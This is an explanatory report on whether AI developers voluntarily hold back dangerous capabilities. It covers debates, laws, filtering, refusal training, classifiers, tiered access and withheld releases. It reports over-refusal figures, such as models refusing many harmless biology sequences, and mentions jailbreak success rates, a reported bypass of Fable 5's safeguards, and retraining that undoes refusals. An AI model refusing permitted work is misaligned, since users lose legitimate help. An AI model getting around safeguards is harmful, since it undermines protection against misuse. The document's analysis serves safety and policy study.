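# Do AI developers restrain dangerous capabilities when no law requires it?

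## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies that train AI systems and the people who work for them. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, whether or not its developer wants users to have it. Many capabilities are both useful and dangerous, since a model that finds a flaw for a program's owner will find the same flaw for a thief. Developers sometimes respond with *restraint*, which means removing, limiting, delaying or withholding a capability they could have offered. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits the harmful use of a capability.

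How urgently governments need to legislate depends partly on how reliable this restraint is. In Europe and the United States, the first laws for *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time, date only from 2024 and 2025. Before that, developers mostly relied on *self-regulation*, rules they set and enforced themselves. They often announced these rules as *voluntary commitments*, public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. Some people conclude that self-regulation works well enough for governments to wait before legislating.

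### The argument from good engineers

In its strongest form the case runs like this:

1. The people who build AI systems understand the dangers of those systems better than anyone else does.
2. They do not want to cause harm.
3. They are able to leave out or limit a dangerous capability.
4. So they restrict the worst capabilities without anyone telling them to.
5. So laws that would force them to do it are less urgent than they seem.

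This argument is a reconstruction. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, defend its premises, though neither defends every part of it.

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* treats AI as an ordinary technology, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. He complains that people who predict disaster write as if engineers will suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. His advice on a malevolent and all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "Don't build one." In *Steven Pinker*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, when the host suggested that engineers have had many opportunities to build destructive power into their systems and have chosen not to, Pinker answered, "Well, except for weapons."

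Pinker's evidence is that accidental deaths in industry, in the home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a "culture of safety" and says that "governments and engineers" together used accident statistics to produce "countless regulations" as well as better devices and designs. Because engineers achieved this decline under regulation, it cannot show what they would have done without it. On the podcast, Pinker allowed that some engineers may be irresponsible and that legal responsibility has to keep them in line.

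LeCun put the claim more bluntly in remarks published by 21st Century Chronicle: "If you realise it's not safe you just don't build it." In a 2019 public exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compared warnings about AI to warnings about cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. His favourite comparison is the jet airliner. He told TIME that nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet in 1960, and that airliners took decades of careful engineering to become as safe as they are. He expects AI to follow the same path of "iterative refinement", but concedes in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have.

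Gizmodo reported Yann LeCun's view that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He had not softened by October 2026, when Forlini (2026) recorded his position in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Later that month he said in Seoul that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The Roots of Progress, a blog on technology and its history, also supports the optimists, arguing that people were testing chatbots and image generators for a wide range of harms while the technology was still young, which is more than anyone did for the first cars or the early drugs.

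One difficulty is that Pinker and LeCun were mostly talking about a different danger, a machine that slips out of its makers' control. That is a kind of engineering failure, and engineers have strong habits for preventing failures. But a model that writes attack software for a criminal has not failed, because it has done what its user asked, and the harm falls on someone who never bought it. Pinker partly recognizes the problem on the podcast, where he exempts weapons from the host's rule about engineers' choices because weapons are meant to destroy people. A capability that serves both defenders and thieves lies somewhere between the airliner and the weapon, and the accident record provides little evidence about it.

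### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives the most direct answer to Pinker in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He notes that the same culture of safety produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. His main objection is that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so nobody can cite it as a reason to stop doing so.

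Pinker and Russell debated this in 2020 in a conversation hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Pinker thought it "self-evidently moronic" to give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure, and did not believe engineers needed a warning against it. Russell replied that testing misses faults even in simple products. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a circuit fault that made some results wrong. Pinker granted that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but still thought Russell's examples were too exotic to belong to ordinary safety work.

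Russell's best evidence came from Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun had said that one would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system. Russell answered that Facebook had built a system that chose what billions of people saw by maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had dropped that objective years before, and Russell said it had done so because the objective was wrong. Both have a point. Facebook did correct its mistake, but after running the system on a global scale. Correcting mistakes this late is tolerable when the harm is slow and reversible, but of little use when it is fast and irreversible. Wildeford makes a similar point in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025). The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but nobody could pass a law after a disaster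 that killed everyone.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, questioned the premise about good intentions. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person, most likely out of greed for power, would release a dangerous system. LeCun's comments in the same thread are awkward to cite against regulation. He wrote that societies use laws to correct badly aligned people and have long done the same with corporations, though he admitted that this sometimes fails with corporations and governments.

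### One programmer, one company, a whole industry

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that individual programmers will not build what they think is too dangerous. The second is that companies will hold back dangerous capabilities even when they could profit from them. The third, which matters most to a legislator, is that restraint across the industry will keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands.

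Suppose ten companies employ a hundred programmers each, and 950 of the thousand would refuse to build a model that writes working attack software for anyone who asks. If the other fifty work at one company, that company can still build the model and sell it to the world. The individual version of the claim would then be true of 95% of programmers, and nine of the ten companies would not have sold the model, but the capability would still be on sale. Pinker offers evidence about what most programmers are like, which cannot settle whether developers restrain a capability, because that depends on the least careful company with the skill to build it.

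A company can also behave badly even if its employees are good people. In the conversation with Pinker, Russell borrowed the computer scientist Danny Hillis's idea that a corporation behaves like an algorithm pursuing a poorly chosen objective, profit. His example was the fossil fuel industry, where the preferences of the people inside "don't count for much" and their role in the company reshapes them. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation: people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". The difference matters little here, because damage that nobody has to pay for is one of the usual reasons for having a law.

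The newest critic at the industry level is Fauchet (2026). In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, he says he does not trust the industry to police itself "however sincere its intentions". He argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. His argument is compatible with everything Pinker says about engineers.

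### Four tests, and a problem with counting what is absent

An act of restraint is good evidence for the claim if it reduced a real danger, the developer gave something up for it, no law required it, and it lasted.

The test is whether withholding a capability left fewer people able to do serious harm. A developer can earn praise without meeting it, by withholding something harmless or something that any user can get from a competitor the same day.

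LeCun's example of car brakes fails the test of cost. Nobody would buy a car without brakes, so we can't learn from their presence how a carmaker behaves when safety conflicts with sales. The same is true of much of AI safety. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) grants some truth to the idea that safety will "take care of itself", since customers who give AI systems critical work will pay for reliable ones, but objects that markets adapt too slowly for anyone to depend on this. Customers also have much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to attack a stranger's files than for one that doesn't wreck their own.

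If a law requires a developer to restrict a model, the restriction shows that the law works, not that the developer would have acted without it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, records that on June 12 the federal government issued an export control directive blocking access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic's April decision may be evidence of restraint, but the loss of access under the June directive is not.

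How long a limit lasts matters because the danger can remain after a developer drops its promise. Wildeford notes that Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. But even a delay of a few months can count as restraint if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the capability would have exploited.

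Restraint is the gap between what a developer offered and what it would have offered had it cared only about sales. We can observe only the actual offer, and no single one of these tests removes that difficulty. Pinker illustrates it unintentionally. He told Russell that his phone does nothing to resist being dropped into a toilet, and that if engineers made one that whined and disobeyed as its battery ran down, "We wouldn't buy one." He is right, but this means a developer that cared only about sales wouldn't make such phones either, so their absence isn't evidence of restraint. His examples of abandoned weapons on the Lex Fridman Podcast have the same flaw. He says that "we thought the better of" schemes to set off earthquakes in enemy countries and to weaponise solar flares, but engineers may have dropped them because they would not have worked.

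A missing feature is therefore not evidence of restraint if nobody wanted to sell it or nobody could build it. The evidence is better if the developer had already built the capability, customers were asking for it, or a rival went on to sell it. The test of cost also helps here, because a developer that gave up revenue must have had a buyer.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Whether a developer's restraint is voluntary depends on what the law requires, and this changed during 2026. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that says which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections, to assess their models for catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Companies were already writing such frameworks, known as *frontier safety policies*, before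 the law required them. According to CSIS, developers must disclose whether they used an outside evaluator but do not have to use one. The law does not forbid any capability. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills that CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains such a provision.

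Mandated transparency blurs the line between voluntary and required restraint. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "the right starting point" and observes that it holds developers to safety commitments. A company that followed its own published framework voluntarily in 2025 now does so in California partly because the law requires it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of such a model must publish transparency reports and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also register and publish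 a safety framework. The catastrophes the law covers involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Incident reports go to officials and not to the public, because the state's public records law does not cover them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17. RAISE, too, leaves the choice of capabilities to the developer, as does Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027 but goes further than the other two laws by requiring outside evaluation.

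The European Union's AI Act goes further still. CSIS judged that its rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, though providers choose how to reduce the risks. Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power over the product itself that the US state laws lack.

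The United States has no federal counterpart. As of November 4, 2026, the current Congress had enacted no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The federal government has acted by executive order instead. An order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and one of June 2026 created a framework under which companies may voluntarily let the government examine models before release. The June 12 export directive did restrict access, but it relied on trade controls and applied to two models from one company.

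Ordinary law still applies to AI. Wildeford notes that regulators fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 telephone law for using a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire. That law punishes people for how they use a tool and doesn't require its maker to leave out any capability, although the prospect of being sued may lead the maker to do so.

Some of the people subject to these laws think they are too weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency was the right policy while the risks were unclear but is no longer enough. He wants the law to require outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and to let the government block the release of models that fail. The companies have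 not committed to hold back such models on their own. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically stopping the release of a model that had not passed an independent safety test, 張 reported.

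## How can a developer remove or limit a dangerous capability?

A developer builds a language model in stages. First, it collects an enormous amount of text and trains the model to predict that text, a long and expensive step called *pretraining*. The model stores what it learns in billions of numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Finally, the developer decides who may use the assistant and on what terms. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an *open-weight model*.

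To limit a dangerous capability, a developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, screen conversations with a separate model, give the full capability only to approved users, or withhold the model entirely. Only data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the capability. The other methods leave it in the weights and are meant to keep users from reaching it.

### Filtering the training data

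*Data filtering* means removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. The developer removes only a small share of the documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. Their test questions covered virology, genetics and laboratory techniques that are relevant to weapons work but harmless in themselves.

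Their filter had two steps. First, a keyword search cleared any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. This cleared about 92 percent of the collection. A small classifier, which the team had trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, could then screen the rest for removal. Because so few documents reached the classifier, it used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training the model.

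The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had caught, 8.42 percent of the pretraining collection. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the standard four-choice test, so the team removed questions that models could guess and added a version in which the model could not compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

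The more important result is that the protection largely held up against tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it, and a few hundred steps of this have been enough to undo earlier protections. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models used them well, so a model with a search tool may recover some of what the filter removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, identifies outside tools as a limit on anything a developer does during training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search finds the material easily, the user could have found it without the model. They add that a company that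 keeps its weights private could use this weakness to give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered material. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood every attack.

A newer study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Removing whole documents wastes harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because the models they could train were too weak to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring. They tried to remove medical knowledge without removing biology. At the largest size they trained, 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the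 computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Both kinds of filter worked better as the models grew, but this trend may not hold for the biggest open-weight models of 2026, which are more than a thousand times larger than the largest model in the study.

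Filtering training data takes little compute. How much ability the model loses depends on what the developer removes, and the loss affects every user. If filtering removes medical knowledge, for example, doctors lose access to it too. The developer must also decide what to filter before pretraining. If it finds a gap in the filter afterward, it must either pretrain again or rely on another method.

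A developer's statement that it filters its data means little without details. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none explained exactly what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of building a language model, is more specific. It describes automated filters for duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Removing this material is sensible, but it does not take away a capability for making weapons.

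### What the filter took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a company in Beijing, provided a rare measurement of filtering on a very large commercial model when it released the roughly three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. It also tested a similar version without the cuts, which gives a figure for the hacking ability it could have offered.

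The test required models to find and exploit real software flaws. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reported that the version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the previous model, K3, 33.3 percent. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points Moonshot would otherwise have gained over K3.

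Moonshot's restriction can look more effective when measured by failure rate. The released model fails on 19 percent of the tasks, twice the rate of the uncut version, which could matter to an attacker who needs several steps in a row to succeed. But K3.1 Pro still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, so Moonshot slowed the capability's growth without preventing a large increase.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It reported that an open rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Kimi would have beaten that score without the filter, but the released version scored lower. Even with the filter, K3.1 Pro was competitive at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

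The model most likely kept so much of its hacking ability because most of that ability was never specific to hacking. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, notice where it goes wrong and write a program that behaves as intended. Fixing the flaw takes nearly all of the same skills. Moonshot kept general coding ability, which its customers pay for, and so also kept much of the model's ability to attack software. Filtering probably works better on biology because more of the danger there lies in particular facts, and a model cannot easily deduce a fact it has never read.

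Even in biology, dangerous work is hard to separate from legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A document or request may look the same whether the person behind it wants a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise their work as ordinary research.

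A narrow filter therefore leaves much of the danger in place, but widening it removes abilities that people use harmlessly. Removing a capability also takes it from defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that could not find flaws would be useless for that.

### Training the model to refuse

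After pretraining, the developer can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer trains the model on examples of such requests paired with the desired replies. It also scores the model's own replies and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the developer trained one copy of the model for capability and another for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to imitate both.

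A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still do the dangerous thing but usually declines. The developer pays for the extra training, but the more visible drawback is that the model also refuses some legitimate requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of how well AI systems screen biological sequences, gave several Claude models a mixture of toxin sequences and harmless ones and counted how often each model refused to engage at all. The count includes refusals caused by other safeguards as well as those caused by training.

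| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 caught nearly as many toxins with less than a fifth as many false refusals, so a developer can substantially reduce false refusals while keeping most of the protection. Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Since all three are Anthropic models, the general claim that Anthropic's models refuse dangerous biology is too imprecise to be useful.

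Refusal training is the easiest of these methods to undo once the weights are public. Rathi and Radford explain that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly makes them usable. Teaching the model to refuse changes what it does with an ability without removing the ability. More training can then reverse that change, sometimes by accident when a company adapts a model to its own business.

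Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. So far, the knowledge has been easy to restore. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering was ten times more robust against deliberate retraining than one of the best unlearning methods.

The methods do work well together, though. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This training made the model bad at using dangerous passages in its prompt, which filtering could not do. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which counters the worry that a model that knows nothing about a subject cannot recognise when to refuse questions about it.

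### Screening conversations with classifiers

A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. It runs on the developer's servers beside the main model and doesn't change that model's weights. Anthropic's version starts from a written list of what it allows and forbids, which the company calls a constitution. A language model uses this list to generate many example conversations, and the company trains one classifier on them to check what users send and another to check what the model writes.

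*Exstill* (2026), a review of how the largest developers screen their traffic, reports the results of Anthropic's 2025 evaluation. The company ran 10,000 artificial *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model past its safeguards, and the share that succeeded fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the model took 23.7 percent more computing, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 more refusals a day for a service that handles a million daily requests.

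Anthropic later reduced both the computing required and the share of harmless queries refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that runs a stronger classifier only on content that a lighter screen has flagged. *Exstill* reports that the later system has a computing overhead of roughly 1 percent and that over a month it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the stronger classifier never checks what the first screen lets through. OpenAI made a similar compromise by using fast classifiers to choose what its slower safety model examines. It sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

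A classifier can have a tiny overall error rate and still be a serious obstacle to chemists, because most people ask about nothing that resembles a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's original system wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26 percent of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that better classifiers can partly solve the problem. Even a very good classifier will still make some of these mistakes, because a question about a toxin does not reveal why someone asked it.

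When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, in June 2026, it accepted a much higher error rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. The company made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

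At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about health and schoolwork. In August it rewrote the rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, these changes cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. Anthropic still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

When a request to Fable is blocked, a weaker model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking techniques. It warns people in computer security to expect frequent switches even on routine work, and advises against using Fable for professional biology. The classifiers that block requests also read files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic charges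 customers for some blocked requests, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

The list of blocked subjects also includes some of the engineering behind frontier models, and Anthropic refuses outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. These blocks may serve a safety purpose, but they also protect Anthropic from competitors, so they are weaker evidence of restraint than the blocks on biology.

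Classifiers can lower a model's performance on work unrelated to the danger. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. In it, Anthropic attributed a loss of 5.1 points on the coding test Terminal-Bench to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks involved no hacking. A loss of that size matters commercially because companies advertise differences of a point or two.

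Users do get past classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely for any model. But the company can repair the classifier without changing the model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks that stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic could make this repair only because it controls the servers Fable runs on. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

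### One model with two levels of access

*Tiered access* gives vetted users abilities that the general public does not get. If a developer cannot tell from a request's wording whether the sender is a defender or a thief, it can check the sender's identity.

Anthropic limits access to dangerous capabilities in its current flagship model by offering it with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply through verification programmes for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Applicants submit evidence of who they are and what they do, and Anthropic decides whether to approve them.

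Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give some idea of what each group receives. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos scored 75.3, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than a point. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos scored 89.6 percent. Fable's classifiers are likely to switch users to an older model for this kind of work.

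Tiering, unlike filtering, lets approved defenders keep the full capability. Moonshot's cut of 9.5 points affects a hospital checking its own software as much as a criminal attacking it, while a hospital with access to Mythos loses nothing. The developer also loses less revenue. Anthropic charges the same price for both versions, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so it still earns money from the dangerous capability and loses only the customers it turns away or annoys. The drawbacks for customers are that vetting takes effort and that Anthropic by default keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

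The weakness is that the full capability is in use, and only the developer's knowledge of its customers keeps it from the wrong ones. That knowledge can be limited. When the June export directive against foreign users took effect, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. Good intentions are harder to verify than nationality. A vetted organisation can also have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and a classifier that the developer has deliberately loosened cannot fully compensate for that.

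### Delaying or withholding release

The most complete restriction is to withhold a finished model from release, at least for a time. Because the model has no users, the developer needs no classifier and wrongly refuses no one, and outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it. A delay also gives the developer time to improve its safeguards. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

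Withholding a model means giving up all the revenue it would have earned and preventing every harmless use of it, so developers tend to treat withholding as temporary and replace it with narrower methods once they can. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from allowing only a handful of organisations to use a Mythos model to selling a public version in less than three months.

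Anthropic has said openly that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched with a crude one that blocked nearly the whole subject. Programmers got the model in June, but biologists could not use it for most of their work. Many people would call that a reasonable trade. Blocking biology questions also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, so it was not purely a sacrifice.

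A developer can end a delay at any time, and a rival can make it pointless by releasing something similar. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Before publication, it could still have added a classifier, turned away a suspicious customer or withdrawn the model. Once people had downloaded the weights, the only protections certain to come with every copy were the gaps that the filter had left in the model's knowledge and any training it had received to refuse requests.

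## What have developers held back when no law required it?

Since 2019, developers have several times withheld a finished model from the public or delayed its release because they thought it was dangerous. In November 2026, Anthropic also delayed training a model. These decisions are better evidence than a chatbot's everyday refusals, because the developer announces what it is withholding and outsiders can see whether a rival offers the same thing.

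### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products on sale, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a paper and the weights of a version less than a tenth of that size, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam.

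OpenAI then released the model in stages: a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5, just under nine months after the announcement. Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) collected the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. Another group retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist movements. A detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but Solaiman and colleagues considered that too unreliable to use alone. They found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already public.

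That could mean the delay worked, or that there was little danger to begin with. The second is likelier, because a version almost as convincing had been public since August with little sign of abuse. By August, more than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the last two months of the delay, anyone could therefore download a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

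No law required OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-2, but the delay did the company little harm beyond irritating other researchers, some of whom accused it of secrecy and some of seeking publicity. The case shows that a developer will wait when it has little to lose by waiting. OpenAI's staged release also gave the industry a procedure that developers later used for more dangerous models.

OpenAI gave up more by restricting Voice Engine, a system that imitates a person's voice from a fifteen-second recording. The company developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its own products. In March 2024 it announced that it would limit the cloning feature to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation in an election year. It also advised banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A year later the feature was still not on general sale.

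OpenAI had built a voice-cloning tool that customers wanted, and no law prohibited its release. The decision to withhold it therefore rates well on cost and legal freedom, and acceptably on duration. It rates poorly on danger because impersonators could already use voice cloning sold by another company, ElevenLabs. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire had received the fake call from President Biden. The man who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs' software, and that it took him less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar.

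### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Software makers had so far repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws, so an attacker with the same model could have found and exploited many of the rest.

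Anthropic instead gave access to a group of technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organisations repair their software before attackers obtained an equally capable model.

This is a much stronger case than GPT-2. The flaws were real, and the partners got a real head start on repairing them, though its value depends on how many they repaired before other models could find them. They had little time to do so. By June 26, eleven weeks after the announcement, the US government had enough security concerns about OpenAI's upcoming GPT-5.6 to ask the company to slow its release.

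Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model. It may have given up less than it seems, since partners' price after their free use ran out was five times that of Anthropic's best public model, and many ordinary customers would not have paid that much. The announcement also advertised the company's lead. But some customers would surely have paid, so Anthropic did lose sales.

No law required Anthropic to make this decision, and the company said its own frontier safety policy did not require it either, which makes it an unusually clear example of a voluntary choice. The decision lasted less than three months, until the launch of Fable 5 in June, but that was long enough to be useful.

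A similar restriction can be much weaker evidence of voluntary restraint if the idea came from someone else. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. To a customer waiting for access, this would have looked much like Project Glasswing, but we can learn little from it about what OpenAI would have done if nobody had asked.

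### Models that do harm before release

OpenAI and Anthropic had already built all of these systems when they decided to withhold them. Withholding a system keeps it from customers, but the developer still has it. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model itself can do damage during testing. The developer can also use the model to help build a more capable one. A developer that chooses not to build the capability avoids all of these risks.

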